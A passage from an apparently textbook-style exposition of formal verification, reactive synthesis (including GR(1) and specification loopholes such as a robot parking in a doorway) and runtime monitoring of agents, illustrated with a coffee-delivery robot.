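Each choice of a person leaves a different remaining program, such as "deliver to Sue" or "deliver to Bill", so a program may have infinitely many possible remainders if there are infinitely many people. Storing the chosen person separately solves this, because only "deliver to p" remains. A program then has finitely many possible remainders, even if it can choose from infinitely many people. The method excludes recursive procedures and a construct that can start any number of copies of a program, because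 both can need unlimited memory, but the coffee robot uses neither.

In their logic for programs, a formula can't refer to the same person at different moments. But it can express the response property using a *register*, a fluent that stores one object, which De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi describe in the 2015 paper. We can add an action that lets the environment mark one person in the queue at any moment, then check that whenever the marked person is in the queue, they eventually get a turn. Since the environment could have marked anyone, the result holds for everyone. An algorithm that always finishes can therefore check whether the coffee robot meets its main requirement, even in an office with infinitely many possible customers.

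### Checking the bound itself

Zarrieß and Claßen object that boundedness is undecidable in general, whereas their own restrictions are ones a developer can check by looking at the form of the axioms and the program. De Giacomo and colleagues partly answer this objection. If the initial situation is within a given bound b, an algorithm can decide whether the theory always stays within b. It modifies the theory so that everything stops just before an action could exceed the bound. The modified theory is bounded by construction, so the algorithm can check whether a stop ever occurs. If none does, the original theory is bounded too.

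If the initial axioms are arbitrary first-order sentences, no algorithm can always decide whether they guarantee the bound at the start. Someone also has to supply the bound b. Trying b = 1, 2, 3 and so on will find a bound if one exists, but will otherwise never end. No algorithm can always decide whether a bound exists, because a Turing machine that marks a new cell at every step stays within some bound exactly if it halts.

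The conditions fit different versions of the coffee robot:

| Version | Finite lists and local effects | Finite lists and acyclic effects | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| k places, ten named people | no, a selection moves people it does not name | yes | yes |
| k places, anyone may ask | no, the list is infinite | no, the list is infinite | yes |
| Unlimited places, anyone may ask | no | no | no |

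Boundedness is the more useful condition for this robot. It would not suit an agent whose axioms include a changeable fact about infinitely many objects, such as "everyone is allowed to order until the manager bans them". The fragments that Claßen and Zarrieß studied, however, allow such facts.

### Programs outside the decidable classes

Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for every program in a class, but a particular program in that class may still be easy to verify. The coffee robot with an unlimited queue meets none of the conditions in the table, but the earlier proof with the measure 3a + c covers it under weak fairness. A program that could take items from the front of an unlimited queue and add others at the back could simulate any Turing machine. The robot only takes requests from the queue, so it is much simpler than the hardest programs in its class.

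The procedures can also finish on programs for which termination is not guaranteed. CheckEG finished in five rounds on the robot with a two-place queue, although that program violates the third restriction.

Some agents keep a commitment even though a given proof system can't prove that they do. Suppose a robot is committed to never spilling its coffee, but it spends its idle time searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and spills the coffee if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the robot never spills its coffee. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the robot keeps its commitment.

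When a checker has run for a day without an answer, the developer usually can't tell whether it needs another hour or will never finish. Changing the agent may be easier than waiting. For example, capping the unlimited queue at 100 places makes the theory bounded and removes the need for a fairness assumption, though people will sometimes find the queue full.

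## Constructing an agent from its specification

Unlike model checking, which requires an existing agent, *reactive synthesis* starts from the specification alone. It either constructs an agent that satisfies the specification or shows that none exists. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for digital circuits in 1957, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied it for LTL specifications in 1989.

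### A game between the agent and its environment

The specifier first divides the propositions into those the agent controls, such as select(Sue), and those the environment controls, such as request(Sue). The agent and the environment then play a game in which they take turns forever, each setting its own propositions at every step, and their moves together form a run. The agent wins if the run satisfies the specification. A strategy is winning if the agent wins every run that can result from it, and a specification is *realizable* if the agent has a winning strategy. For a realizable LTL specification, a strategy with finite memory is always enough, so it can run as an ordinary program.

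Some specifications are satisfiable, meaning that at least one run satisfies them, but unrealizable. Suppose the robot has a light that must be on exactly when Sue is about to ask for coffee, G(light ↔ X request(Sue)):

- One run that satisfies this is the run on which the light stays off and Sue never asks.
- No strategy guarantees it, because Sue can look at the light and do the opposite.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose that at every step the environment picks a number x, the agent picks a number y, and the two must be equal. In *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025), the environment moves first, so the agent can copy x. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the agent moves first, so it would have to guess x.

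In games with LTL specifications, one of the two players always has a winning strategy. If a specification is unrealizable, the environment therefore has a strategy that defeats every agent, and a tool can show the specifier that strategy. For example, if the specification is G F *empty* and the queue has two places, the environment wins by sending a new request whenever the queue is about to become empty.

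### Why full LTL is so expensive

LTL synthesis can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. One reason is that a short formula may require an agent with a very large memory. Suppose each visitor to the office wears a badge with an n-bit number, and the robot sees one badge at each step. At some point, someone asks the robot whether it has seen the current badge before, and it must answer immediately. An LTL formula for this only has to compare two badges bit by bit, so its length grows in proportion to n.

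There are 2ⁿ badges, and any set of them may have passed before the question. If two different sets left the robot in the same memory state, it would give the same answer after both, and for some badge one of those answers would be wrong. The robot therefore needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) memory states, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for ten-bit badges. A program could record which badges have passed in 1,024 bits of memory, one for each badge, but an algorithm that lists the agent's states one by one could not finish in any practical amount of time.

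The standard algorithm reaches this size in two exponential steps. It first translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, as a model checker does. Such an automaton may have to guess, for example, that the robot will never select another request. One correct guess about a run is enough for model checking, but in a game the environment chooses the rest of the run after the guess and can prove it wrong. The algorithm therefore has to make the automaton deterministic, which can add a second exponential. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) credits Pnueli and Rosner with the proof that no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case.

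### The GR(1) form

Most practical work on robots avoids this cost by restricting the specification. *Generalized Reactivity(1)*, or GR(1), which Nir Piterman and colleagues introduced in 2006, allows only formulas of the form

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₖ).

The left side of a GR(1) implication contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the agent's guarantees. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ describes the permitted steps, and the remaining conditions must hold infinitely often. Maderbacher and Bloem explain the name by comparison with general reactivity specifications, which can join several such implications. GR(1) allows only one, with any number of conditions on each side.

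The response property fits this form if the specifier adds a variable *pending*, which becomes true when Sue asks and false when the robot selects her request. The guarantee is then G F ¬pending. Weak fairness similarly fits on the left side, but strong fairness does not, because it is an implication between two recurring conditions.

An assumption that something happens infinitely often can easily be too weak. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) includes a model of automatic emergency braking. An earlier version of the model assumed only that urgent hazards are absent infinitely often and that milder hazards are absent infinitely often. The two kinds could then alternate forever, and the car might never move. The model now assumes that the road is infinitely often free of both kinds at the same time.

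### Three nested fixpoints

GR(1) synthesis works backwards through the game, much as CTL model checking works backwards through a model. Let Pre(S) be the set of states where, for every move the environment may make, the agent has a permitted reply that puts the next state in S. Below, ν marks a greatest fixpoint and μ a least one.

| Goal | States from which the agent can win |
|---|---|
| G p | νZ. p ∧ Pre(Z) |
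| F p | μY. p ∨ Pre(Y) |
| G F p | νZ. μY. (p ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) |
| G F a → G F p | νZ. μY. νX. (p ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬a ∧ Pre(X)) |

The first row finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, which is also the basis of shields, programs that correct another agent's actions at run time. The last row is GR(1) with one assumption and one guarantee. Its three fixpoints have different jobs:

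1. The outer one, Z, requires that after reaching p, the agent can still win the rest of the game.
2. The middle one, Y, starts near p and grows in stages. Each stage adds states from which the agent can get to an earlier stage.
3. The inner one, X, lets the agent remain at the same stage while a is false. Whenever a is true, the agent has to be at p or move to an earlier stage.

There are finitely many stages, so if a holds infinitely often, the agent keeps reaching p. If a stops holding, the agent may wait forever.

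With several conditions, the algorithm computes a set Zⱼ for each guarantee gⱼ:

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. (gⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X)).

After the last guarantee, the agent goes back to the first, and the algorithm repeats the whole computation until none of the sets Zⱼ shrinks further. The agent may wait as long as any single assumption stays false. The finished strategy needs extra memory only for the number of the guarantee the agent is working towards.

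### Polynomial in states, exponential in variables

The running time of GR(1) synthesis is polynomial in the size of the game but singly exponential in the size of the specification. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes it as polynomial, and *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) as singly exponential. On a game with N states, m recurring assumptions and k recurring guarantees, the algorithm takes time O(N³mk). But a specification describes the states through variables, and v yes-or-no variables can give 2ᵛ states. As Kouteili and colleagues note, the game is therefore exponentially larger than its description. Each additional variable can double N, which multiplies the bound by eight.

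GR(1) does not avoid the heavy computation for the badge robot, because the specifier would have to supply the robot's memory as variables, about one for each of the 1,024 badges. GR(1) takes little computation for commitments that need little memory, which include most of the commitments in the coffee example.

### The robot in the doorway

The form "assumptions imply guarantees" has a loophole, because the agent also satisfies the implication if it makes an assumption false. Suppose a door separates the kitchen from Sue's office. The environment opens and closes the door, but cannot close it while the robot is in the doorway. The robot can't deliver if the door stays shut, so the specifier writes

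G F *door opens* → G F *deliver*.

The intended strategy is to wait until the door opens, go through, deliver the coffee and return for the next cup. But the robot can also satisfy its specification without delivering any coffee, by entering the doorway and staying there. The door can then never close, so it can never open again, and the assumption is false on every such run.

The algorithm does not favour the first strategy. When the robot is in the doorway, it remains in the inner set X whether it goes on to deliver coffee or stays put. Delivering coffee is allowed because it reaches the goal, and staying put is allowed because the door does not open. The finished program can therefore contain either move.

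Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert developed a test for this problem. It keeps the assumptions, removes the agent's other obligations, and replaces its goals with one that is impossible:

G F *door opens* → G F *false*.

An agent can win this game only by violating an assumption. If it can win from a state that the environment can reach, the specification is not *well-separated*. The doorway robot wins by parking, so its specification is not well-separated. The test for this is a fixpoint computation, like ordinary GR(1) synthesis, and an existing solver can run it.

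In this case, the specification can be repaired by assuming that the door *is open* infinitely often. A robot parked in the doorway then makes the assumption true and still has to deliver. The specifier could also forbid the robot to stop in the doorway. That would rule out the parking strategy, but the test would still report a problem because it does not take the robot's own rules into account.

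Conner and colleagues found a false alarm of this kind. They assumed that their delivery robot never carries two items at once, and the test reported that the robot could violate this assumption by picking up a second item, even though the robot's own rules already forbade that. When they rewrote the assumption to constrain the next state instead of the current one, the alarm disappeared. In all seven specifications they compared, the solver produced the same strategy before and after the change.

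Another approach changes the synthesis algorithm so that it accepts only strategies that always leave the environment able to satisfy its assumptions. Conner and colleagues cite several such methods, but their own software instead tests the specification before synthesis and inspects the strategy afterwards.

### Robots that give up

*Realizability Is Not Enough* shows how this loophole appears in realistic specifications. Conner and colleagues wrote software that synthesizes supervisors for robots. A supervisor starts an action such as "move" or "grab", waits for the report "completed" or "failure", and chooses the next action. The difficulty is that an action might fail every time, in which case no supervisor can guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. They compared two ways of dealing with this:

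- **Fair-Outcome** adds an assumption for each action that can fail: G F(try → X completed).
- **System-Goal** adds no assumption. Instead, it weakens the guarantee to G F(goal ∨ *some attempted action did not complete*).

The Fair-Outcome assumption often does not require repeated attempts to succeed eventually. In some of the specifications, the robot has to write a log entry after every failure. While it does so, it is not trying to move, so "try → X completed" is true at that step. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail while the implication still holds infinitely often, which satisfies the assumption. The specification is then unrealizable.

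An obvious repair is to add a *pending* variable that becomes true at the first attempt and stays true until the action is completed. The assumption becomes G F(pending → X completed), which log entries no longer satisfy. But the robot can now make the assumption false by giving up after a failure, just as it can by parking in the doorway. If it never attempts the action again, the action can't be completed and *pending* stays true forever.

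The study made six comparisons. Two used a coffee maker, one with actions that always succeed and one with actions that can fail. Two used a simulated delivery robot, one without storage doors to open and one with them. One used a puzzle about ferrying animals across two rivers, and one used a quadcopter. Conner and colleagues also tried two encodings, one with a separate proposition for each action and one that numbers the actions. In the table, "controller" means that the software produced an executable supervisor, and "trap" means that the strategy contains a cycle from which the robot can never reach its goal.

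| | System-Goal | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, no failures | controller | controller | controller |
| Coffee maker, with failures | controller | controller | controller |
| Two rivers | controller | unrealizable | controller |
| Delivery without doors | controller | unrealizable | trap |
| Delivery with doors | controller | unrealizable | trap |
| Quadcopter | controller | controller | trap |

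For the delivery robot with doors, the two Fair-Outcome results come from the numbered encoding alone, because the other encoding produced no result within ten hours. The first row compares only the encodings, because all the formulations coincide when there are no failures. System-Goal without a pending variable was the only formulation that gave executable controllers in all six comparisons with both encodings. Adding the pending variable left one case unfinished.

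For the delivery robot without doors, Conner and colleagues ran Fair-Outcome with pending 44 times, varying the encoding and the order of the variables. Every specification was realizable, and every strategy contained a trap. In one of them, the robot repeatedly tries to put down an item, sometimes successfully, but after a failed move it never moves again, so the task becomes impossible.

Adding a further guarantee, that the robot infinitely often either has nothing pending or tries again, did not change the resulting strategies. A robot that gives up makes the assumption false, which releases it from the new guarantee as well as the old ones. A rule requiring retries would have to be a safety rule, because the solver enforces safety rules even if a recurring assumption fails later.

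The software finds traps by searching the finished strategy for cycles with no path to a recurring goal. For the audited strategies, this amounts to checking the CTL formula AG EF *goal*. Every trap came from a specification that was not well-separated, but several other such specifications led to usable controllers. The two checks are therefore complementary, since the well-separation test finds a risk in the specification and the cycle search looks for actual traps in the strategy.

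A robot can pass both checks and still never reach its goal, because a path to the goal may always exist without the robot ever taking it. System-Goal guarantees progress only if failures eventually stop. If the gripper fails once an hour forever, the robot can satisfy its specification without delivering anything, even if most attempts succeed. On the quadcopter, the audited goal was that the program finishes or reports failure, so a controlled landing after an error also counted. In flight tests, the drone landed as intended when it temporarily lost its position signal.

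The number of variables is only a rough guide to how long the solver takes. With separate propositions for each action and System-Goal, the quadcopter specification had 175 propositions, and the solver took about 20 seconds on average to decide that it was realizable. The specification for the delivery robot with doors had 71, and the same step took more than seven hours, though with different solver settings. Numbering the actions reduced this to about four minutes in the one ordering tested both ways.

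### Repairing a specification

When a specification is unrealizable, the specifier has to strengthen an assumption or weaken a guarantee. The same choice comes up after deployment if the environment violates an assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter that controls two devices' access to a shared connection on a chip. The arbiter must eventually answer every request, never give both devices access at once, and give neither device access while the connection is locked.

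These rules are satisfiable but unrealizable, because a user could lock the connection forever. The original specification therefore assumes that it is never locked, G *unlocked*. A single moment of locking then makes the assumption false for the entire run, and the specification no longer guarantees anything about the arbiter's behaviour. Georgescu and colleagues discuss three repairs:

1. An earlier method removed both the assumption and the rule about locking. The result is realizable, but the arbiter ignores the lock.
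2. The specifier can assume that nobody locks the connection while a device has access, G(access → unlocked).
3. The specifier can assume that the connection is unlocked infinitely often, G F *unlocked*. This permits temporary locks and keeps all the guarantees.

The second repair also formally keeps all the guarantees, but its assumption is logically equivalent to the arbiter's own rule, G(¬unlocked → ¬access), so its effect depends on who moves first. If the arbiter moves first, the assumption forbids users to lock the connection during access. If the users move first, the arbiter can see that the connection is locked and violate the assumption by giving access anyway. When the connection stays locked forever and a device is waiting, the arbiter can satisfy the implication only in this way. The third repair avoids this problem because the arbiter cannot influence whether anybody unlocks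 the connection.

Georgescu and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches for several possible repairs and ranks them. In their five case studies, they found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees. They warn that specifiers may choose assumptions to make synthesis succeed, whether or not the real environment satisfies them.

### Controllers for infinitely many environments

The computation is certain to reach the fixpoints only if the game has finitely many states. Maderbacher and Bloem consider a robot on a track whose ends are at positions *min* and *max*. At each step, the robot can move one place left or right or stand still, and the wind may push it one place in either direction. The robot must visit both ends infinitely often, on the assumption that the wind blows infinitely often in each direction. The robot can't influence the wind, so it can't cheat as the doorway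 robot does.

For a track of fixed length, this is an ordinary GR(1) problem. To obtain one controller for all lengths, their method works as follows:

1. Synthesize controllers for a few short tracks.
2. Find what the controllers have in common, and write a general program in which *min* and *max* appear as variables.
3. Propose an invariant and a ranking function for the general program.
4. Check whether these prove the program correct for every track length. If they fail for some length, synthesize a controller for that length too, and start again from step 2.

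The resulting program stores which end it is heading for, takes a step in that direction unless the wind would carry it too far, and turns round when it arrives. Its size does not depend on the length of the track. Maderbacher and Bloem prove that the general problem is undecidable, even if the problem is decidable for each individual length, so the loop may run forever.

Other methods replace numbers with finitely many true-or-false statements about them, and add more statements when needed. Liveness is difficult for these methods because there may be no finite list of statements that shows that a number that keeps increasing eventually passes every limit.

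### Solvers for full LTL

Researchers still develop solvers for full LTL despite its worst-case complexity. The reactive synthesis competition SYNTCOMP compares solvers on a shared library of specifications. The competitions from 2018 to 2021 ranked solvers both by how many problems they solved and by the size of the systems they produced (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2024). *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) covers separate tracks for LTL, LTL on finite traces and a type of game that LTL solvers use internally.

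Language models are now competitive with these solvers. In an abstract for the 2026 SYNT workshop, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues describe a method in which a reasoning model writes a hardware design, a model checker tests it against the specification, and the reasoning model uses the checker's feedback to repair any errors. The method solved more benchmark problems than the previous year's SYNTCOMP winner, and it can also construct designs with parameters. Accepted designs can be trusted even if the language model is unreliable, because the model checker has verified them. But the language model's repeated failure to find a design does not show that the specification is unrealizable.

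Another line of research uses logic on finite traces. LTLf has the same operators as LTL, but its formulas describe runs that end. LTLf synthesis is also doubly exponential in the worst case, but its solvers usually perform better because they can use ordinary deterministic automata, which read a finite word and then accept or reject it. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends this advantage to endless behaviour using Manna and Pnueli's classes. An LTLf+ specification applies LTLf formulas to the prefixes of an infinite run and requires each formula to hold for all prefixes, at least one, infinitely many, or all from some point on. It can combine these requirements with "and", "or" and "not".

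On a finite trace, G(request → F select) means that a selection follows every request before the trace ends. An infinite run satisfies the response property if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes satisfy this formula. LTLf+ can express everything that LTL can, and its synthesis problem has the same worst-case complexity as LTL's.

The related logic PPLTL+ uses formulas about the past. It is as expressive as LTL, but synthesis takes only singly exponential time in the length of the formula. The badge robot is still no easier to construct. It needs a number of memory states doubly exponential in the length of its LTL formula, so a PPLTL+ formula for the same task must be exponentially longer.

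*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first solvers for both logics. One version solves a single game with a complicated winning condition, and the other divides it into a series of simpler games. The second was often, but not always, faster.

### Filling in a Golog program

Synthesis can start from a Golog program that leaves some choices open, such as which request to serve next, and look for choices that satisfy a temporal goal. Hofmann and Claßen divide the program's actions into the agent's and the environment's. At each point, the agent's policy selects some of the actions that the program allows. This selection must include every action available to the environment, which then picks one action from the selection. Several requests can therefore arrive in a row before the robot acts, as in the coffee example,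 whereas players alternate in the usual games.

Their algorithm turns the finite model that Zarrieß and Claßen built for verification into a game whose states also record which part of the goal is still unmet. The algorithm always terminates under the restrictions that make verification decidable for acyclic theories. It also allows incomplete initial axioms, which a propositional specification cannot express.

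The goals, however, are LTLf formulas, which apply only to executions that end. A policy must keep returning to points where the program may stop and the agent has nothing more to do. Hofmann and Claßen assume that the environment eventually stops acting too.

The original coffee robot doesn't fit this framework, because its program never reaches a point where it may stop. Suppose we allow it to stop after any round, with the goal that every request has led to a selection by the time it stops. If the queue has at least two places, the office can keep sending new requests before the robot has dealt with the old ones, so the robot never reaches a point where it could stop with its goal satisfied, and no policy meets the definition. Yet the robot's ordinary program serves every request in turn and satisfies the response property on infinite runs.

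## Monitoring a running agent

Model checking and synthesis both take place before an agent starts, and their guarantees depend on a model of the agent or its environment. When nobody has such a model, or nobody trusts it, the alternative is *runtime verification*, in which a program called a *monitor* reads the agent's actions as they happen and compares them with a specification. A monitor works with the real agent, but at any moment it has only a finite prefix of the agent's infinite run.

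### Three verdicts

Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined the standard verdicts in a logic called LTL₃. It has the same formulas as LTL, but evaluates them on prefixes:

- **True**, if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula. The prefix is then *good*.
- **False**, if no infinite continuation satisfies it. The prefix is then *bad*, which is the same as "hopeless" in the proof that splits a property into safety and liveness.
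- **Not yet known**, written "?", in all other cases.

The first two verdicts are final, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one. The third may be temporary or permanent. A prefix is *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so the monitor will answer "?" forever. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, point out that "?" doesn't necessarily mean the prefix is ugly. For example, the formula ¬select(Bill) U select(Sue) requires Sue to get a turn before Bill. While the robot only waits, the verdict is "?", but selecting Sue's request would make the verdict true and selecting Bill's would make it false.

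The verdict on a compound formula can't always be computed from the verdicts on its parts. Before the monitor has read anything, F request(Sue), F ¬request(Sue) and F request(Bill) all have the verdict "?". F request(Sue) ∨ F ¬request(Sue) is true of every run, so its verdict is "true", but the verdict on F request(Sue) ∨ F request(Bill) is "?". Bauer and his co-authors concluded that LTL₃ can't be defined step by step from the parts of a formula.

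Amjad and colleagues define LTL₃ by assigning two sets to each formula. One contains every prefix and complete run that settles the formula as true, and the other contains those that settle it as false. The "true" set for "A or B" contains everything in the "true" sets for A and B, plus every prefix whose complete continuations each belong to at least one of those two sets. Amjad and colleagues also proved that the complete runs in such a set determine its prefixes, so LTL₃ is ordinary LTL presented in more detail.

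### Rewriting the formula at each step

*Formula progression* is a simple way to build a monitor. Researchers in automated planning introduced it in the 1990s. After each position, the monitor replaces its formula with what the rest of the run still has to satisfy:

| Formula | What remains after this position |
|---|---|
| p | *true* if p holds here, otherwise *false* |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | what remains of φ, or F φ |
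| G φ | what remains of φ, and G φ |
| φ U ψ | what remains of ψ, or both what remains of φ and φ U ψ |

"Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the monitor rewrites the formulas they connect.

Suppose a monitor checks two commitments on the coffee robot's run. R is the response property G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)), and B is ¬select(Bill) U select(Sue).

| Latest action | What remains of R | What remains of B |
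|---|---|---|
| none yet | R | B |
| wait | R | B |
| requestCoffee(Sue) | F select(Sue) ∧ R | B |
| selectRequest(Sue) | R | *true* |
| pickupCoffee | R | *true* |

Sue's request adds the obligation F select(Sue). When she is selected, this obligation becomes "*true* or F select(Sue)", which simplifies to *true*. The monitor can then stop checking B, but what it has to check for R is the same as at the start.

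Simplification keeps the formulas short, although in some cases they still grow exponentially. It can also be necessary for a correct verdict. Suppose Sue must eventually get a turn, and neither Sue nor Bill may get one after the kitchen closes. If the kitchen closes before Sue's turn, the remaining formula contains both F select(Sue) and G(¬select(Sue) ∧ ¬select(Bill)). These contradict each other, so the prefix is bad. But a simplifier that applies only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" treats them as unrelated, so as long as the robot selects neither person, both stay unchanged and the monitor keeps returning "?".

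Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives exactly the LTL₃ verdicts if the simplifier detects every formula that is true of all runs and every formula that is true of none. The simplifier can do this by building Büchi automata for the remaining formula and its negation at each step and searching them for cycles, but this is slow. Bauer and colleagues instead construct a complete deterministic monitor in advance, from automata for the formula and its negation. Each new action then takes one table lookup, but the size of the table can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

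### Why the response property never gets a verdict

Take any prefix of any run, however long. It can continue in these two ways, among others:

1. Sue asks for coffee, and then the robot waits forever. The run violates the response property.
2. The robot selects a request from Sue, and then waits forever while nobody asks for anything. The run satisfies the response property, because the selection answers every request Sue has made.

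The prefix is therefore neither good nor bad. This is true of every prefix, so every prefix is ugly. If Sue asked 10,000 steps ago and has heard nothing since, the verdict is still "?".

Monitors can check some liveness properties, although people sometimes conclude that they can check only safety. For example, a monitor can confirm the liveness property F select(Sue) when the robot first selects a request from Sue, but can never refute it. For the safety rule against picking up a second cup, a monitor can catch a violation but can never confirm that there will be none.

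A monitor is useless for a property if no prefix can refute or confirm it, which happens exactly when the property and its negation are both liveness properties. The negation of the response property is true if Sue asks at some point and never gets a turn afterwards. Any prefix can be continued to make that true, so the negation is a liveness property, as is the response property itself.

### From weak to strong monitorability

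Between these extremes, Amjad and colleagues classify properties by how much a monitor can determine about them. They checked all their proofs in Isabelle/HOL. In the table below, each class contains the ones under it. The examples are adapted to the coffee robot, and each belongs to its own class but not to the class below it.

| Class | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly monitorable | at least one prefix is good or bad | X request(Sue) ∨ G F *empty* |
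| BLS-monitorable | no prefix is ugly | G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)) ∨ F *cancelled* |
| Obligation | the property combines safety and guarantee properties using "and" and "or" | G ¬request(Sue) ∨ F(request(Sue) ∧ F select(Sue)) |
| Safety or guarantee | a prefix exposes every violation, or a prefix confirms every success | G(holding → X ¬pickup) |
| Strongly monitorable | every run has a good or bad prefix | "the robot selects a request from Sue within its first ten steps" |

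The first example is true immediately if the first action is a request from Sue. After any other first action, it reduces to G F *empty*, which no finite prefix can prove true or false.

The name BLS comes from the initials of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. In the second example, the manager can always cancel the coffee service and release the robot from its commitment, so no prefix is ugly. But if the manager never cancels, the monitor never reaches a verdict, so it can't report a neglected request. A property that is monitorable in this sense may therefore be of little use to someone who wants to know whether Sue is being served.

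The third example requires that if Sue ever asks, she gets at least one turn afterwards. A request followed by a turn confirms it. If she never asks, the property holds but no finite prefix confirms it, so it is not a guarantee property. If she asks and waits forever, the property fails but no finite prefix refutes it, so it is not a safety property either. Strong monitorability requires a verdict on every run, so only properties that are both safety and guarantee properties are strongly monitorable. The rule about the second cup is not, because a monitor never reaches a final verdict on a robot that obeys it.

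Checking the clauses of a specification one by one can mislead for the weakest class, because the whole specification may not be weakly monitorable even when every clause is. "The first action is a request from Sue, or the queue is empty infinitely often" is weakly monitorable, and so is "The first action is not a request from Sue, or the queue is empty infinitely often". Together they require that the queue be empty infinitely often, which is not weakly monitorable. Combining finitely many BLS-monitorable clauses always gives a BLS-monitorable specification, but combining infinitely many may not. For example, "Sue gets at least n turns" is BLS-monitorable for each n, but requiring it for every n means that she gets infinitely many turns, and no prefix can settle whether she does.

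Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that sorts formulas in this way and ran it on 97 standard LTL patterns collected by Matthew Dwyer and others. Of these, 55 were BLS-monitorable: 40 can only be refuted, 6 can only be confirmed, and 9 can be either confirmed or refuted. Developers can use the result to decide which alarms are worth programming, and sometimes to spot a mistake in a formula. For example, a rule meant only for the start of a run may allow both verdicts, but if a G is put in front by mistake, it can only be refuted.

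### Competing definitions

The word "monitorable" has no agreed meaning. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) trace part of the confusion to a much-cited definition by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. Under that definition, a property is monitorable after a given prefix of an execution if some finite extension of the prefix settles whether the property holds. Later researchers wanted a definition that didn't depend on a particular prefix. Most required the condition to hold for every prefix, which gives BLS-monitorability. Others required it for at least one prefix, which gives weak monitorability. This seems closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended, since they call a property non-monitorable if no prefix meets the condition.

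Some researchers are stricter and count only safety properties as monitorable. They would reject "the robot never spills coffee, and Sue eventually gets a turn", because a monitor can detect a spill but not an endless wait. Aceto and colleagues also found an error in another well-known paper, whose definition was meant to cover exactly the safety and guarantee properties but also admitted G F s ("s holds infinitely often").

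One approach is to start from what the monitor should guarantee. It must be sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict, but a monitor that never gives any verdict is also sound. A developer can therefore also require that the monitor reach a verdict on some run, that a verdict always remain possible, or that the monitor detect every violation. Each requirement narrows the set of properties that can be monitored. This approach seems the most practical because developers can choose what the tool has to do instead of arguing about what "monitorable" means.

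The answer also depends on whether the agent might stop. LTL₃ assumes that another action always follows. Aceto and colleagues prove that if the agent may stop at any time without the monitor detecting it, a monitor can give a correct final verdict on every execution only for the property that permits everything and the property that permits nothing. The proof considers an agent that stops before its first action. If this empty execution satisfies the property, the monitor has to accept it before any action occurs. Since that verdict is final, the monitor also accepts every other execution. If the empty execution violates the property, the monitor has to reject everything for the same reason.

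If the monitor can detect that the agent has stopped, the difficulty disappears, because the execution is complete and either satisfies or violates each property.

### Provisional verdicts

When a monitor can never reach a final verdict, it can give provisional ones. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed this in the logic RV-LTL, which divides "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitor chooses between them by evaluating the formula as if the run ended at the current position. For Sue's response property, the verdict is "presumably false" while she has an unanswered request and "presumably true" otherwise.

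This works as a display of open obligations, but it gives little information about how the run will continue. The verdict is the same whether Sue made her request one step ago or 10,000 steps ago. Amjad and colleagues object that RV-LTL evaluates unfinished runs by rules made for finished ones. Their example is a light that alternates between on and off forever. It satisfies G F *on*, yet the verdict flips at every step, because a finite execution satisfies G F *on* exactly when the light is on at the execution's last position. Similarly, the verdict on G F *empty* depends only on whether the robot's queue is empty now.

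For safety properties, the new verdicts add nothing. Until a violation occurs, the only possible provisional verdict is "presumably true".

### Using what is known about the agent

LTL₃ verdicts are based on every conceivable continuation, including those that the agent could never produce. If the developer has a model of the agent, the monitor can consider only the continuations that the model allows. Bollig describes a system that takes routine steps until either an error or a certain harmless event occurs, and takes only routine steps after that. A monitor with this model can confirm that an error never occurs once it sees the harmless event, whereas no prefix could confirm this without the model.

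With such a model, a monitor can even reach a final verdict on the response property. In the earlier model, the coffee machine can break permanently, so if it breaks while Sue is in the queue, the monitor can report a violation immediately. But if a technician then repairs the machine and Sue gets her coffee, that verdict was wrong. Faulty models cause wrong verdicts in monitoring just as they do in model checking. If the model includes the coffee robot's verified program, the verdict on the response property is true before the first action, and the monitor can then detect only whether the robot does something the model excludes.

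A model can also help when the monitor cannot observe everything. In another of Bollig's examples, the monitor cannot observe an error directly, but an observable sign always follows eventually. The monitor therefore detects every error, but there is no limit on how long this takes, because the system may behave normally for any number of steps before the sign appears.

### Knowing when to give up

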